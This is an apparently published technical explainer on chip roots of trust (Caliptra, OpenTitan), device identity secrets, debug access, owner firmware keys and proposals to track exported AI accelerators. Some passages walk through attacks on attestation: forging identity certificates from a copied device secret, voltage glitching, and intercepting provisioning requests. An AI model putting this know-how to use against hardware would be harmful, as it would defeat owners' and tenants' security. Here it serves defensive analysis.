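Publishing the source code would let owners look for flaws and unwanted functions. AMD published the source code of the firmware behind its encrypted virtual machines in 2023. Source code is much more useful if owners can compile it and get exactly the file that the vendor signed. For encrypted microcode, they would also need the decryption key. Publishing the source code might well have exposed EntrySign years earlier, since a cryptographer who saw CMAC used in place of a hash would probably have objected.

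A vendor that won't publish its source code can instead place it in escrow with a third party, which releases it to customers if the vendor goes out of business or stops supporting the product. But customers couldn't sign anything they built from that code, so the processor would reject it. To be useful for repairs, the escrow would also have to include the signing key, and anyone who stole that key could sign patches for every processor that accepts it. It would be safer for the vendor to sign a final update in advance that lets each owner install its own key, and to deposit that update instead of the signing key. The third party would still have to guard the update, because an intruder who obtained it could use it to install their own key.

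## Factory secrets: device identity and debug access

An owner that could sign all the firmware and microcode on its machines would still depend on what the factory put into each chip. The factory stores the secret that the chip's identity is based on, and the tokens and key hashes that control who can open the chip for debugging. A buyer can't replace any of these, but some designs let the buyer add its own secret, which changes the chip's identity.

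### From the unique device secret to the running firmware

Caliptra's unique device secret is a random value of 512 bits. The fuses hold it in scrambled form. At each cold boot the hardware unscrambles it, uses it to derive the chip's first identity key and erases the working copy, so firmware never handles it. The chip then works down a chain of seeds, using a key derivation function (KDF) to mix something new into each. In slightly simplified form:

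factory seed = KDF(unique device secret)

local seed = KDF(factory seed, field entropy)

first firmware seed = KDF(local seed, hash of first firmware, owner key, debug state)

running firmware seed = KDF(first firmware seed, hash of main firmware)

Field entropy is random data that the owner burns into fuses after delivery. According to CHIPS Alliance, each seed produces a private key that signs a certificate for the next public key in the chain.

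| Identity | Who signs its certificate | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Factory identity (IDevID) | The vendor's certificate authority | Never |
| Local identity (LDevID) | The factory identity key | When an owner burns field entropy |
| First firmware identity | The local identity key | When the first firmware, owner key or debug state changes |
| Running firmware identity | The first firmware identity key | When anything above it or the main firmware changes |

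Nobody can reverse the derivation, and no stage can access the previous stage's seed. If an attacker exploits a flaw to steal the running firmware's key, the owner can install a corrected version, which will have a different key. If an attacker steals the unique device secret, however, neither the vendor nor the owner can give the chip a new factory identity, and the factory certificate is valid until the end of the year 9999.

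### What a copy of the secret can forge

Suppose a technician copies a chip's unique device secret before the chip reaches a cloud company. Later, on an ordinary computer, the technician can do the following:

1. Derive the private key of the factory identity. The vendor's genuine certificate already vouches for the matching public key.
2. Generate a new key pair and sign a certificate that presents it as the chip's local identity.
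3. Sign the certificates below it, filling in whatever firmware hashes, owner key and debug state a verifier expects.
4. Sign the verifier's fresh random number with the last key.

All the signatures are valid, so a tenant who checks only that the certificates lead back to the vendor will accept them. To receive the tenant's data, the technician must also redirect its connection.

The copy works for only one chip and doesn't include the private keys that sign firmware. The technician therefore still can't run new code on the real chip, unless its maker also used this secret to seal Caliptra's ownership record. In that case, the technician could forge the record.

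### How a secret can leave the chip

CHIPS Alliance points out that an attacker in the supply chain has almost unlimited time to work on a chip, and cites *One Glitch To Rule Them All* (2021) as an example. In that paper, Buhren and colleagues disturbed the supply voltage of AMD server processors while the Secure Processor's boot ROM was checking a key. The ROM then accepted their key in place of AMD's, so they could run their own code on the Secure Processor and extract the secrets from which its attestation keys are derived. With those secrets they could forge attestation reports for AMD's confidential virtual machines, even for firmware versions that the processor had never run.

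The attack worked on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, the only generations with this feature at the time. An attacker needed physical access to one genuine processor, but not to the victim's machine. AMD couldn't replace the ROM in processors it had already sold. Zen 4 and Zen 5 came later, so the paper is not evidence that they have the same weakness.

Attackers can also try to read the fuses directly. CHIPS Alliance wants chipmakers to shield the fuses well enough that reading them destroys the chip. An attacker who extracted the secret would then have to slip a counterfeit chip into the supply chain to use it.

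The scrambling adds little protection against a capable attacker. Its key is part of the circuit design and is the same in every chip, so an attacker can sacrifice one chip to learn it. CHIPS Alliance expects any secret of this kind to become worthless within "a number of quarters". OpenTitan also scrambles its secrets with a shared key, because the chip has nowhere else to store a unique one, according to the fuse controller's *Theory of Operation*. The vendor presumably already knows the key because it supplied the circuit design.

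### Secrets made inside the chip and outside it

In newer versions of Caliptra, the chip can generate its own unique device secret. The test equipment sets a request bit while the chip is in its manufacturing state, and the boot ROM then takes 512 bits from the chip's random number generator and sends them to the fuse controller. Otherwise, external equipment, typically a hardware security module (a sealed computer built to guard keys), generates the secret and injects it into the chip.

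OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes the same choice between injecting secrets and having the chip generate them. For injection, the chip sends out a public key, and the security module encrypts the new secrets so that only that chip can read them. When the chip generates its own secrets, it exports only the public key of its factory identity, and the security module signs a certificate for that key. Injection is popular with factories because, according to OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, a security module can generate good secrets much faster than the chip can.

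A secret generated inside the chip is better for the buyer because, if the chip works as designed, no copy exists anywhere else. If the factory injects the secret, the buyer has to trust that the factory erased its copy. CHIPS Alliance also warns that a malicious injection system could put the same secret into several chips.

The buyer still has to trust the vendor's random number generator. An attacker on the factory network might also intercept the chip's request for a certificate and substitute a different public key. The vendor would then certify the attacker's key as belonging to a genuine chip. Caliptra 1.0 had no defence of its own against this. Under CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the chip now attaches a check code to the request, and the security module verifies the code before it signs. OpenTitan has a similar check, but it relies on the wafer maker not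 colluding with the company that packages and tests the chips.

Such checks don't restrain a dishonest vendor, because the vendor runs the certificate authority. The certificate fields that CHIPS Alliance specifies also don't record how the factory obtained the secret, so a buyer can't learn this from a finished chip's certificate. A buyer that wants secrets generated inside the chip has to require this in the contract.

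### Adding a secret the factory never had

Field entropy is Caliptra's remedy for a stolen unique device secret. If the technician has already copied the secret, the cloud company can proceed as follows when the chip arrives:

1. In a controlled room, the company instructs the chip to burn field entropy. The chip should mix a value from the company with one from its own random number generator, so that the company doesn't have to rely on the generator alone.
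2. The company resets the chip, which derives a new local identity.
3. The chip presents the new public key in a certificate signed with its factory identity key. The company checks the certificate and adds the key to its list of accepted devices.
4. From then on, the company's verifier accepts attestation from this chip only if it leads back to the listed key.

The technician can still derive the factory identity and use it to certify a false local identity. But the verifier rejects the false identity because its key isn't on the company's list. The technician would also need the field entropy to derive the real key.

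Caliptra has 32 bytes of fuses for field entropy. The specification describes them as four 8-byte slots in one place and two 16-byte slots in another, while the more recent provisioning guide lists four slots. An owner that fills only one 8-byte slot adds 64 random bits. Someone who knows the unique device secret and the chip's public key could then test guesses on their own computers until one produced the right key. This would take up to 2⁶⁴ attempts, which a very well-funded attacker might manage. Under CHIPS Alliance's own threat model, any algorithm with less than 128 bits of security counts as providing none. By that standard, an owner should fill two 8-byte slots at a time, which is possible only twice.

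The remedy works only if the first connection between the chip and its owner is secure. If the technician can intercept the connection at step 3, they can send their own public key with a valid signature from the factory identity. The company would then put the technician's key on its list and reject the real chip. CHIPS Alliance therefore says that the owner can't rely on the factory signature alone. Connecting to the chip by a direct cable in a guarded room provides evidence that the key came from the real chip, but this is a lot of work for a company that receives ten thousand chips already installed in racks. Afterwards, the company must not accept another local identity for that chip just because the factory identity has signed it.

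Field entropy protects an owner better against a thief than against the vendor. CHIPS Alliance leaves it to the chipmaker to supply the code that mixes and burns the new value, and a malicious version could keep a copy of the value or choose a predictable one. An owner that can read and compile the code has some protection, because Caliptra's firmware also needs the owner's signature.

A second-hand buyer may find that earlier owners have used up the fuses. CHIPS Alliance accepts this and says the feature is mainly for people who buy new parts. The chip remains usable, but the buyer has to keep the existing local identity and hope nobody extracted the secrets while others had the chip. Repairs carry a similar risk, because someone at the repair shop could extract the field entropy along with the unique device secret. An owner that expects to send chips away should keep some fuses free and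 repeat the whole procedure when the chips return.

Owners don't have to burn field entropy. If they don't, the chip computes its local identity from blank fuses, so anyone who has the unique device secret can compute it too. Even when the owner burns it, it protects only verifiers that use the owner's list. The technician can still fool a tenant who trusts the vendor's certificate instead.

### How OpenTitan gives each owner a new identity

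OpenTitan's design renews the chip's owner identity whenever ownership changes. According to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, the chip derives its keys in three main steps, again slightly simplified:

vendor root key = KDF(factory secret, ROM hash, device number, debug state)

intermediate key = KDF(vendor root key, second factory secret, ROM extension hash)

owner key = KDF(intermediate key, owner secret, owner's firmware and settings)

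Someone who has copied both factory secrets can compute the intermediate key but not the owner key, because the owner secret didn't exist when the chip left the factory. (The chip uses a separate version of this chain to seal data. That version replaces the firmware hashes with values that stay the same through approved updates, so that an update doesn't lock the owner out of its own data.)

OpenTitan's documents differ on where the owner secret comes from. *Identities and Root Keys* says that the vendor provides it during the transfer. The older ownership specification and *Device Attestation* say that the ROM extension sets it to a new random value from the chip's own generator. These descriptions are compatible if "the vendor" means the vendor's code. The vendor signs the ROM extension, which can read the owner secret and hides it from the owner's own software, so a malicious ROM extension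 could leak it.

| | Caliptra's field entropy | OpenTitan's owner secret |
|---|---|---|
| Who generates it | The chip, with a value from the owner mixed in | The chip, running the vendor's ROM extension |
| When | When the owner asks for it | At each ownership transfer |
| Where the chip stores it | Fuses | Flash |
| Can a later owner get a new one? | Only if enough fuses are left | Yes |

OpenTitan's approach is better for resale because flash doesn't run out after two or four owners. Caliptra's has the advantage of letting the owner contribute some of the randomness.

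Installing a new ROM extension on a second-hand OpenTitan chip may invalidate the factory certificate of its identity. *Device Attestation* acknowledges that the buyer then has to rely on a certificate the seller provides, unless the industry shares a registry of devices.

### Certificates from the owner's own authority

An owner can also run its own certificate authority and issue each chip a certificate when it arrives. The Open Compute Project has drafted a specification for this. A data centre with devices from a dozen vendors could then check them all against its own root key. It would need to trust each vendor's certificate authority only on the day it certified the device. Someone who broke into the vendor's authority a year later could make counterfeits that would fool anyone still relying on the vendor, but not this owner. The draft suggests certifying the local identity. If the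 owner has burned field entropy, this also protects against a stolen unique device secret.

The owner could instead certify an identity further down the chain. If it certifies the first firmware identity, the certificate is valid only for that firmware and that owner configuration, because changing either gives the chip a different key. The verifier then doesn't have to check those measurements separately. But if someone reinstalls the old firmware, the chip gets the old key back and the certificate becomes usable again. An owner that finds a flaw in the firmware therefore has to revoke the certificate as well as install an update.

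Several parties can certify the same device. The cloud company might certify the local identity while a tenant certifies the first firmware identity, and the device would present whichever certificate a verifier asked for. The tenant would then no longer depend on the cloud company's authority for later checks, but it would still need good evidence at the start that the key belonged to the real chip.

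An ordinary certificate request doesn't prove which device sent it. It is signed with the key that needs the certificate, which proves only that the sender has that key. The Open Compute Project's draft puts the request and a fresh random number in an envelope signed with a key that the device's existing certificates already cover. This suits Caliptra, which doesn't produce a certificate request for its local identity. The draft is unfinished and has only a sentence or so on how to install the resulting certificate. For now, CHIPS Alliance leaves owners to devise their own procedures.

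An OpenTitan owner can certify its new owner identity as soon as it takes over the chip. OpenTitan expects the owner to keep a registry that links each owner identity to the chip's factory identity. Without this registry, the owner couldn't tell which of its certificates to withdraw when the vendor revoked a chip.

### Who provisions the chip and who certifies it

A large buyer can do without the vendor's certificate from the beginning. Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, in *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, slides for a 2025 workshop by engineers at Google and Microsoft, set out three arrangements:

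| Arrangement | Who puts in the unique device secret | Who certifies the factory identity | What arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner designs its own chip | The owner | The owner, at the factory or later | A chip from the owner's own production line |
| A vendor builds chips for one owner | The vendor | The owner, on delivery | A chip with a secret but no certificate |
| A vendor sells to anyone | The vendor | The vendor | A finished chip, to which the owner can add field entropy |

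When a vendor builds chips for one owner, its test equipment collects a certificate request from each chip, and the vendor sends the requests to the owner over a secure channel. The owner signs them when the chips arrive. The vendor's certificate authority has no part in this, so the owner's verifier doesn't need to accept certificates signed by that authority. If it rejects them, the vendor can't create a false chip just by certifying a key.

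The vendor could still cheat in other ways. It installed the secrets, so it may have copies, and it could add a few requests for chips that don't exist. The owner should therefore match each request to a chip it has physically received, and burn field entropy as well. The arrangement also makes resale harder. If a chip has no vendor certificate, only the first owner vouches for its identity, so the next buyer would have to trust that owner or test the chip another way.

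Most buyers of standard processors are in the open-market arrangement, in which the vendor controls both the secret and the certificate. Their only remedies are field entropy and their own certificate authority, and the chip must support them.

### Repair access in OpenTitan

The only way to debug a production OpenTitan chip is to move it permanently into a repair state using the vendor's repair token. Each chip has its own token, which the factory programs early in testing.

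An attacker has virtually no chance of guessing a token, because each has 128 bits and the chip permits a total of 24 state changes and attempts in its lifetime, according to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the life-cycle controller. The chip counts each attempt before it checks the token, so an attacker can't gain extra guesses by cutting the power after a wrong one. An attacker could use up the attempts, but this would only leave the chip in its present state and make it impossible to repair.

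Moving to the repair state erases the owner's flash and also changes the chip's keys, because the chip derives them partly from its current state. According to OpenTitan, the key change prevents the vendor from using the token to impersonate the owner or read data the owner has sealed. The chip also can never return to production, which its owner would certainly notice, so the token is much more useful for disabling a chip than for spying on its owner.

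A buyer can prevent its chips from entering the repair state by ordering them in PROD_END, a variant of the production state. The vendor then can't fully diagnose a chip that fails in service, so the buyer might have to settle for a replacement. This tradeoff is probably worthwhile for a buyer with sensitive data.

Destroying an OpenTitan chip is easier than unlocking it for debugging. A command sent through the test port moves the chip into a scrap state, in which it never runs again. The command requires neither a token nor the owner's consent, so anyone who can connect to the port can send it.

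### Temporary debugging in Caliptra

OpenTitan's designers considered a temporary debug mode for production chips and rejected it, because an outsider could take over the chip without its processor detecting this. Caliptra has such a mode. Version 2.1 of CHIPS Alliance's hardware specification describes the procedure:

1. Someone sets a debug pin before Caliptra comes out of reset. Caliptra's hardware erases its working copies of the unique device secret and the field entropy.
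2. A tester asks for one of up to eight levels of access.
3. The chip replies with its device number and a 48-byte random number.
4. Whoever holds the private keys for that level signs the reply with both an elliptic-curve key and a quantum-resistant one.
5. The boot ROM compares the hash of the matching public keys with a value in the fuses, checks both signatures and signals that the chip may open that level.

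The lowest debug level opens Caliptra and the control unit beside it. The chipmaker decides what the other levels open, which could include the test circuits of the whole processor. The factory burns the hashes of the debug keys into the chip, so the vendor normally holds the private keys. Unlocking any level doesn't require the owner's signature. A buyer that commissions its own chips could have the hashes of its own debug keys burned in instead.

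The vendor could sign the random number from its own office, and vendor firmware can run the exchange after the machine has started, but somebody must still have set the pin before the reset. The pin is a good safeguard if setting it requires opening the case. It is much weaker if the baseboard management controller can set it, so a buyer should ask how the board's designer connected the pin.

CHIPS Alliance calls the erasure of the secrets irreversible in one passage and temporary in another. "Temporary" seems more accurate for ordinary debugging, because the fuses keep the secrets and the chip can return to normal use after a cold boot. The erasure covers only Caliptra's secrets. Depending on the chipmaker, a customer's data may remain readable elsewhere in the processor, so an owner should clear the memory before anyone opens the debug port.

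While a chip is being debugged, a verifier can detect it from Caliptra's certificates, and the chip no longer has the keys to prove its genuine identity. After a cold boot with debugging locked, the chip derives its old keys again, and the register that records firmware changes is reset. Its attestation would then probably look the same as before, so a tenant couldn't tell from it that somebody had debugged the machine earlier. The owner therefore needs its own records of who had access.

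Caliptra also has a permanent repair state like OpenTitan's. Entering it from production requires a token and a second physical pin, and Caliptra clears its secrets when the chip enters this state. Moving a chip to the scrap state also requires a pin, which makes remote sabotage harder than if a command were enough.

| | OpenTitan's repair state | Caliptra's temporary debugging | Caliptra's repair state |
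|---|---|---|---|
| What opens it | A token unique to the chip | A pin and two signatures | A pin and a token |
| Who normally holds the token or keys | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor |
| What the chip erases first | The owner's flash | Working copies of Caliptra's secrets | Working copies of Caliptra's secrets |
| Can the chip return to normal use? | No | Yes, after a cold boot | No |

PROD_END gives less protection in Caliptra than in OpenTitan. It rules out the repair state, but the hardware specification still allows temporary debugging with signed requests. The provisioning guide, however, lists debug unlocking only for the ordinary production state. A buyer that wants a chip nobody can unlock for debugging should therefore ask which debug key hashes the factory has burned into the fuses, who has the private keys, and whether the chipmaker can leave those fuses blank and lock them,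 rather than rely on the state's name.

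## What buyers of AI accelerators can own

An owner key is useful only if the chip a buyer orders will accept it. Caliptra and the Open Compute Project's ownership-transfer specification describe how an accelerator could accept one, but a published design doesn't show what is in a finished product. The ownership-transfer specification doesn't name any product that follows it, not even one from Nvidia, although two Nvidia engineers wrote it.

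### Commitments and finished products

The Caliptra specification lists three companies that have committed to building Caliptra into their chips. According to CHIPS Alliance, Google and Microsoft have made that commitment for cloud chips they design themselves, and AMD for its server chips. Nvidia isn't on the list, although it is one of Caliptra's four founding companies. AMD's commitment probably concerns its main server processors, because the same passage emphasizes that AMD is one of the two key suppliers of those, so it may not cover AMD's AI accelerators.

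Caliptra's scope includes GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, but its top priority is main processors. CHIPS Alliance's slide presentation *Caliptra* also names GPUs as a target but doesn't identify a finished part.

None of these documents establishes whether any accelerator on sale in late 2026, from Nvidia, AMD, Huawei or a cloud company, accepts a buyer's key. Until the documentation for the exact model shows otherwise, it is safest to assume that the vendor alone controls the firmware.

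Most buyers also have little say in how Caliptra develops. Anyone may contribute code, attend meetings or use the design, but a committee of the four founding companies settles major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. Smaller cloud companies and governments have no vote. If each founding company has one vote, a change needs three votes, so any two companies can block it. Two of the founders, AMD and Nvidia, sell accelerators to other companies. The other two, Google and Microsoft, design their own accelerators but also buy them, so they have reason to want strong owner controls.

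### Which parts of Caliptra a chip includes

A vendor could truthfully advertise a chip as containing Caliptra while giving the buyer little control. The simplest version, which CHIPS Alliance calls passive mode, uses the Caliptra core on its own. The core checks its own firmware, records measurements of the chip's other firmware and signs attestation statements, while the chipmaker's separate security engine handles security for the rest of the chip. In this mode, signing the core's firmware doesn't let the owner block the firmware that runs the accelerator's calculations, unless the chipmaker has added that ability.

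The fuller version, the Caliptra subsystem, adds the control unit that manages ownership records, circuits for handling fuses, and standard procedures for updates and recovery. Even in this version, ownership transfer is available only if the chipmaker includes it.

| What the chip includes | What the owner can do |
|---|---|
| Caliptra core only | Check which firmware the chip measured, and approve the core's own firmware |
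| Caliptra subsystem without ownership transfer | Veto new firmware that Caliptra checks, after burning a permanent key hash into fuses |
| Caliptra subsystem with ownership transfer | Veto new firmware, then remove the key and sell the chip |
| The same, with no vendor recovery key in the fuses | The same, without the risk of a vendor override |

Version 1.0 of the Caliptra specification came out in March 2024, and version 2.0, which introduced the subsystem, came out in July 2025. An accelerator with a 1.x version therefore lacks the standard control unit, and its vendor would have to build an equivalent to offer ownership transfer.

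Large chips often take years to design, so many of the chips on sale at the end of 2026 probably have designs that predate version 2.0. A company that helped write the specification could have started working with version 2.0 before its release, since the source code was public during development. A buyer that wants ownership transfer should ask for a demonstration on a production chip, in which someone installs a key, locks it, cuts the power and tries to start firmware that wasn't signed with that key.

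The Caliptra trademark may eventually make these comparisons easier. The committee of founding companies decides who may use it, and CHIPS Alliance plans to have the software kit for the control unit reviewed against the trademark's requirements. The slides also list the circuit description, the ROM and the firmware as audited under the Open Compute Project's security review programme. This goes further than NCC Group's 2023 review, which formally covered only the ROM and firmware. However, an audit of the shared design doesn't show a buyer which optional features a particular chipmaker enabled.

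### Attestation without the vendor's servers

A buyer that can't install its own key may still be able to check what its accelerators are running. It should ask who certifies each chip's identity and whether it can do the checking itself. A verifier needs three things from the vendor:

- the certificate at the top of the chain, to confirm that the chip is genuine
- the expected measurements for each firmware release
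- an up-to-date list of revoked certificates

If the vendor publishes these as files, the buyer can download them and run its own verifier, even in a building with no internet connection. The main drawback is that the buyer's list of revoked certificates gets out of date. If someone steals a chip's identity key on Monday and the buyer next updates its files on Friday, an impostor could pass the check until then.

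The vendor could instead offer an online service that examines each statement and returns a verdict. This is easier for the buyer, but the vendor can then stop the checks by closing the buyer's account, perhaps on its government's orders. A buyer whose software refuses to send work to unverified chips would have to change that software or leave the chips idle. The service could also record which chips it checked and the network addresses the requests came from, so the vendor would know roughly where the chips were. The service could therefore allow milder forms of remote shutdown and tracking without any hidden function in the chip.

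Switching to another country's vendor doesn't remove these problems. A Chinese company that replaces Nvidia's GPUs with Huawei's Ascend accelerators no longer has to worry about American pressure on its supplier, but it still needs to find out whether Huawei will let it install a key or run its own verifier.

### China's accusation and Nvidia's denial

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20. The regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and told the company to submit supporting material, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

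The regulator attributed its claims to unnamed American experts. This is weak evidence, because nobody can check what the experts examined or whether they were describing the H20. They might have meant only that such functions were possible, not that Nvidia had installed them.

Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Chinese authorities also sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20, with the strongest warnings about government and national security work. The warnings are consistent with both a sincere fear of backdoors and a wish to help Chinese chipmakers.

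Nvidia first replied on the day of the summons, in an email to a Chinese newspaper. It denied that its chips had backdoors or gave anyone a means of remote access or control. Nvidia argued at greater length in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Its main example is the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. Clipper gave the government access through stored keys, and researchers found flaws that could let others tamper with it. Nvidia argues that a kill switch would similarly give attackers a single point from which to disable many chips.

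This is a good argument against building a kill switch, but it doesn't show that the H20 lacks one. Nvidia's post recommends independent security validation in general, but it offers no outside audit of the H20, no firmware source code and no test that a customer could repeat.

Nvidia's argument about single points of failure also applies to the keys that vendors use to sign firmware, as the MSI leak showed. Where a chip accepts firmware on the vendor's signature alone, anyone who steals the vendor's key, or can force the vendor to use it, could sign firmware that shuts the chip down. A vendor that truthfully says its chips have no kill switch could therefore still create one later.

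### US proposals to verify where chips are

The US Congress wants to know where exported accelerators are because smugglers have been moving them to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Lawmakers also fear that Chinese companies obtain chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia or use them remotely.

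The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. It is one of three chip-security bills that may go into the Senate's version of the annual defence act. Rehman expected the defence act's final text in December. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the US government up to a year after enactment to require the new safeguards.

The bill doesn't necessarily require a tracking function inside the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists options that include inspections of the buyer's premises, company statements about where its chips are, and location checks that use network signals. The US Commerce Department would decide which to use. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections may be predictable. A smuggler who knew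 the date could move chips back into the building before the inspectors arrived.

In a location check over a network, a trusted server would presumably send the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and time the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so the reply time sets an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a request and receives a valid reply four milliseconds later, the round trip was at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip that signed the reply is within 600 kilometres and can't be in China. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network could also cause the delay. The check also assumes that nobody has copied the chip's identity key. A smuggler with a copy could have an ordinary computer in Singapore answer while the real accelerator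 ran elsewhere. US regulators therefore have as much reason as buyers to want factory secrets that nobody can copy.

Industry and Congress disagree on whether these measures are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately assured him that tracking is feasible but put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this. The two positions may be closer than they look, since a company might be able to build a tracking function without being confident that it would work against determined smugglers. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET),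 assesses how viable and cost-effective the various methods are.

Nvidia has itself begun to require a form of location checking. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US export-control agency. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia also checks in person that chips are still where they should be.

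This is consistent with Nvidia's denial of secret tracking, because the affected customers know about the tool, but it weakens one of the company's arguments. In its post about backdoors, Nvidia distinguished hardwired kill switches from optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's location finder. But some neoclouds now have to use Fleet Intelligence. They might be able to switch it off, but they would then risk their supply of new chips, so Nvidia doesn't need a technical lock to enforce the requirement.

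### What an owner key would settle

If the H20 had accepted owner keys under dual signing, with no vendor override, a Chinese buyer could have protected itself against some of the functions the regulator described, depending on where those functions were located.

| Where the tracking or shutdown function might be | Would an owner key help? |
|---|---|
| In a future firmware update | Yes, because the owner can refuse to sign it |
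| In the firmware on the chip at delivery | Only if the owner can find the function and the vendor will sign a version without it |
| In the boot ROM or hidden circuits | No |
| In an outside service that the chip's software needs | No, unless the owner can replace the service |

The first row is important because it covers policy changes after the sale, such as a US tracking requirement introduced a year later. A buyer that used its veto would still miss later security fixes if every new release included the tracking.

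To check firmware already on the chip, the buyer would first need source code that matched the vendor's signed file. Once the buyer had checked the firmware, owner keys would let it ensure that the chip kept running that version. A published audit without an owner veto would be less useful, because the next update could make the audit out of date.

Full control for the buyer would make some US proposals harder to enforce, because the buyer could remove a location check that depended on firmware. Dual signing, which requires both the vendor and the buyer to sign firmware before it can run, is a possible compromise. The vendor would refuse to sign firmware without the location check, and the buyer would refuse to sign firmware with anything more intrusive. The US and the buyer's government might both accept this if the vendor published the code for the check. However, the buyer could also refuse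 to sign a correction to a faulty check, so US regulators might still insist on inspections.

Owner keys alone would do little to stop smuggling. A buyer could make its accelerators less useful to a thief by locking them on arrival. But a dishonest buyer could unlock them before passing them on, and under trust on first use the next holder could install its own key without identifying itself. An owner key shows who controls the firmware but not whether that party acquired the chip legally.

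### Renting instead of buying

A tenant who rents an accelerator from a cloud provider doesn't own the chip's root of trust. The provider decides which firmware to install, within any limits the chip's vendor sets. The tenant can refuse to use a machine that fails attestation, but normally can't veto the next firmware update. Governments can also restrict tenants directly. The US Commerce Department has new rules on remote access to chips, and Nvidia says it is implementing them worldwide.

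If the cloud company designed the accelerator, it may hold both the vendor's and the owner's signing keys, in which case dual signing provides no independent check. Caliptra in Google's or Microsoft's own chips could give tenants better evidence of which firmware is running, but it wouldn't by itself let them influence what that firmware does.

Hillier and Zhang outline two ways to give tenants more control, though they describe the discussion as still at an early stage:

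- The tenant's code key stays in temporary memory. The cloud company controls the board's separate root of trust, which sends the key to the device at each start. To take the machine back, the company can cut the power and send a different key.
- The tenant's code key is locked into the device, but the cloud company holds the locking key. The company can then replace the tenant's key when the rental ends.

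In the second arrangement, the vendor must also sign the firmware that handles ownership commands. Otherwise a tenant could presumably sign a version that ignored the cloud company's command to take the machine back.

The tenant would have less freedom than "owning" the code key suggests. Hillier and Zhang assume that a signing service would approve only firmware that the parties had agreed on, so the cloud company would still control what runs. If the company also needed some firmware that it alone could sign, the device would have to support a third layer of signatures for the tenant. Version 1.0 of their specification does not include that layer.

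Temporary keys would suit short rentals better, because replacing a locked code key can use up fuses. If a new tenant arrived every day and each replacement burned two fuses, a chip with 256 fuses would run out after 128 days. Temporary keys use no fuses, but after every restart the tenant has to check through attestation that the cloud company has sent the right key.
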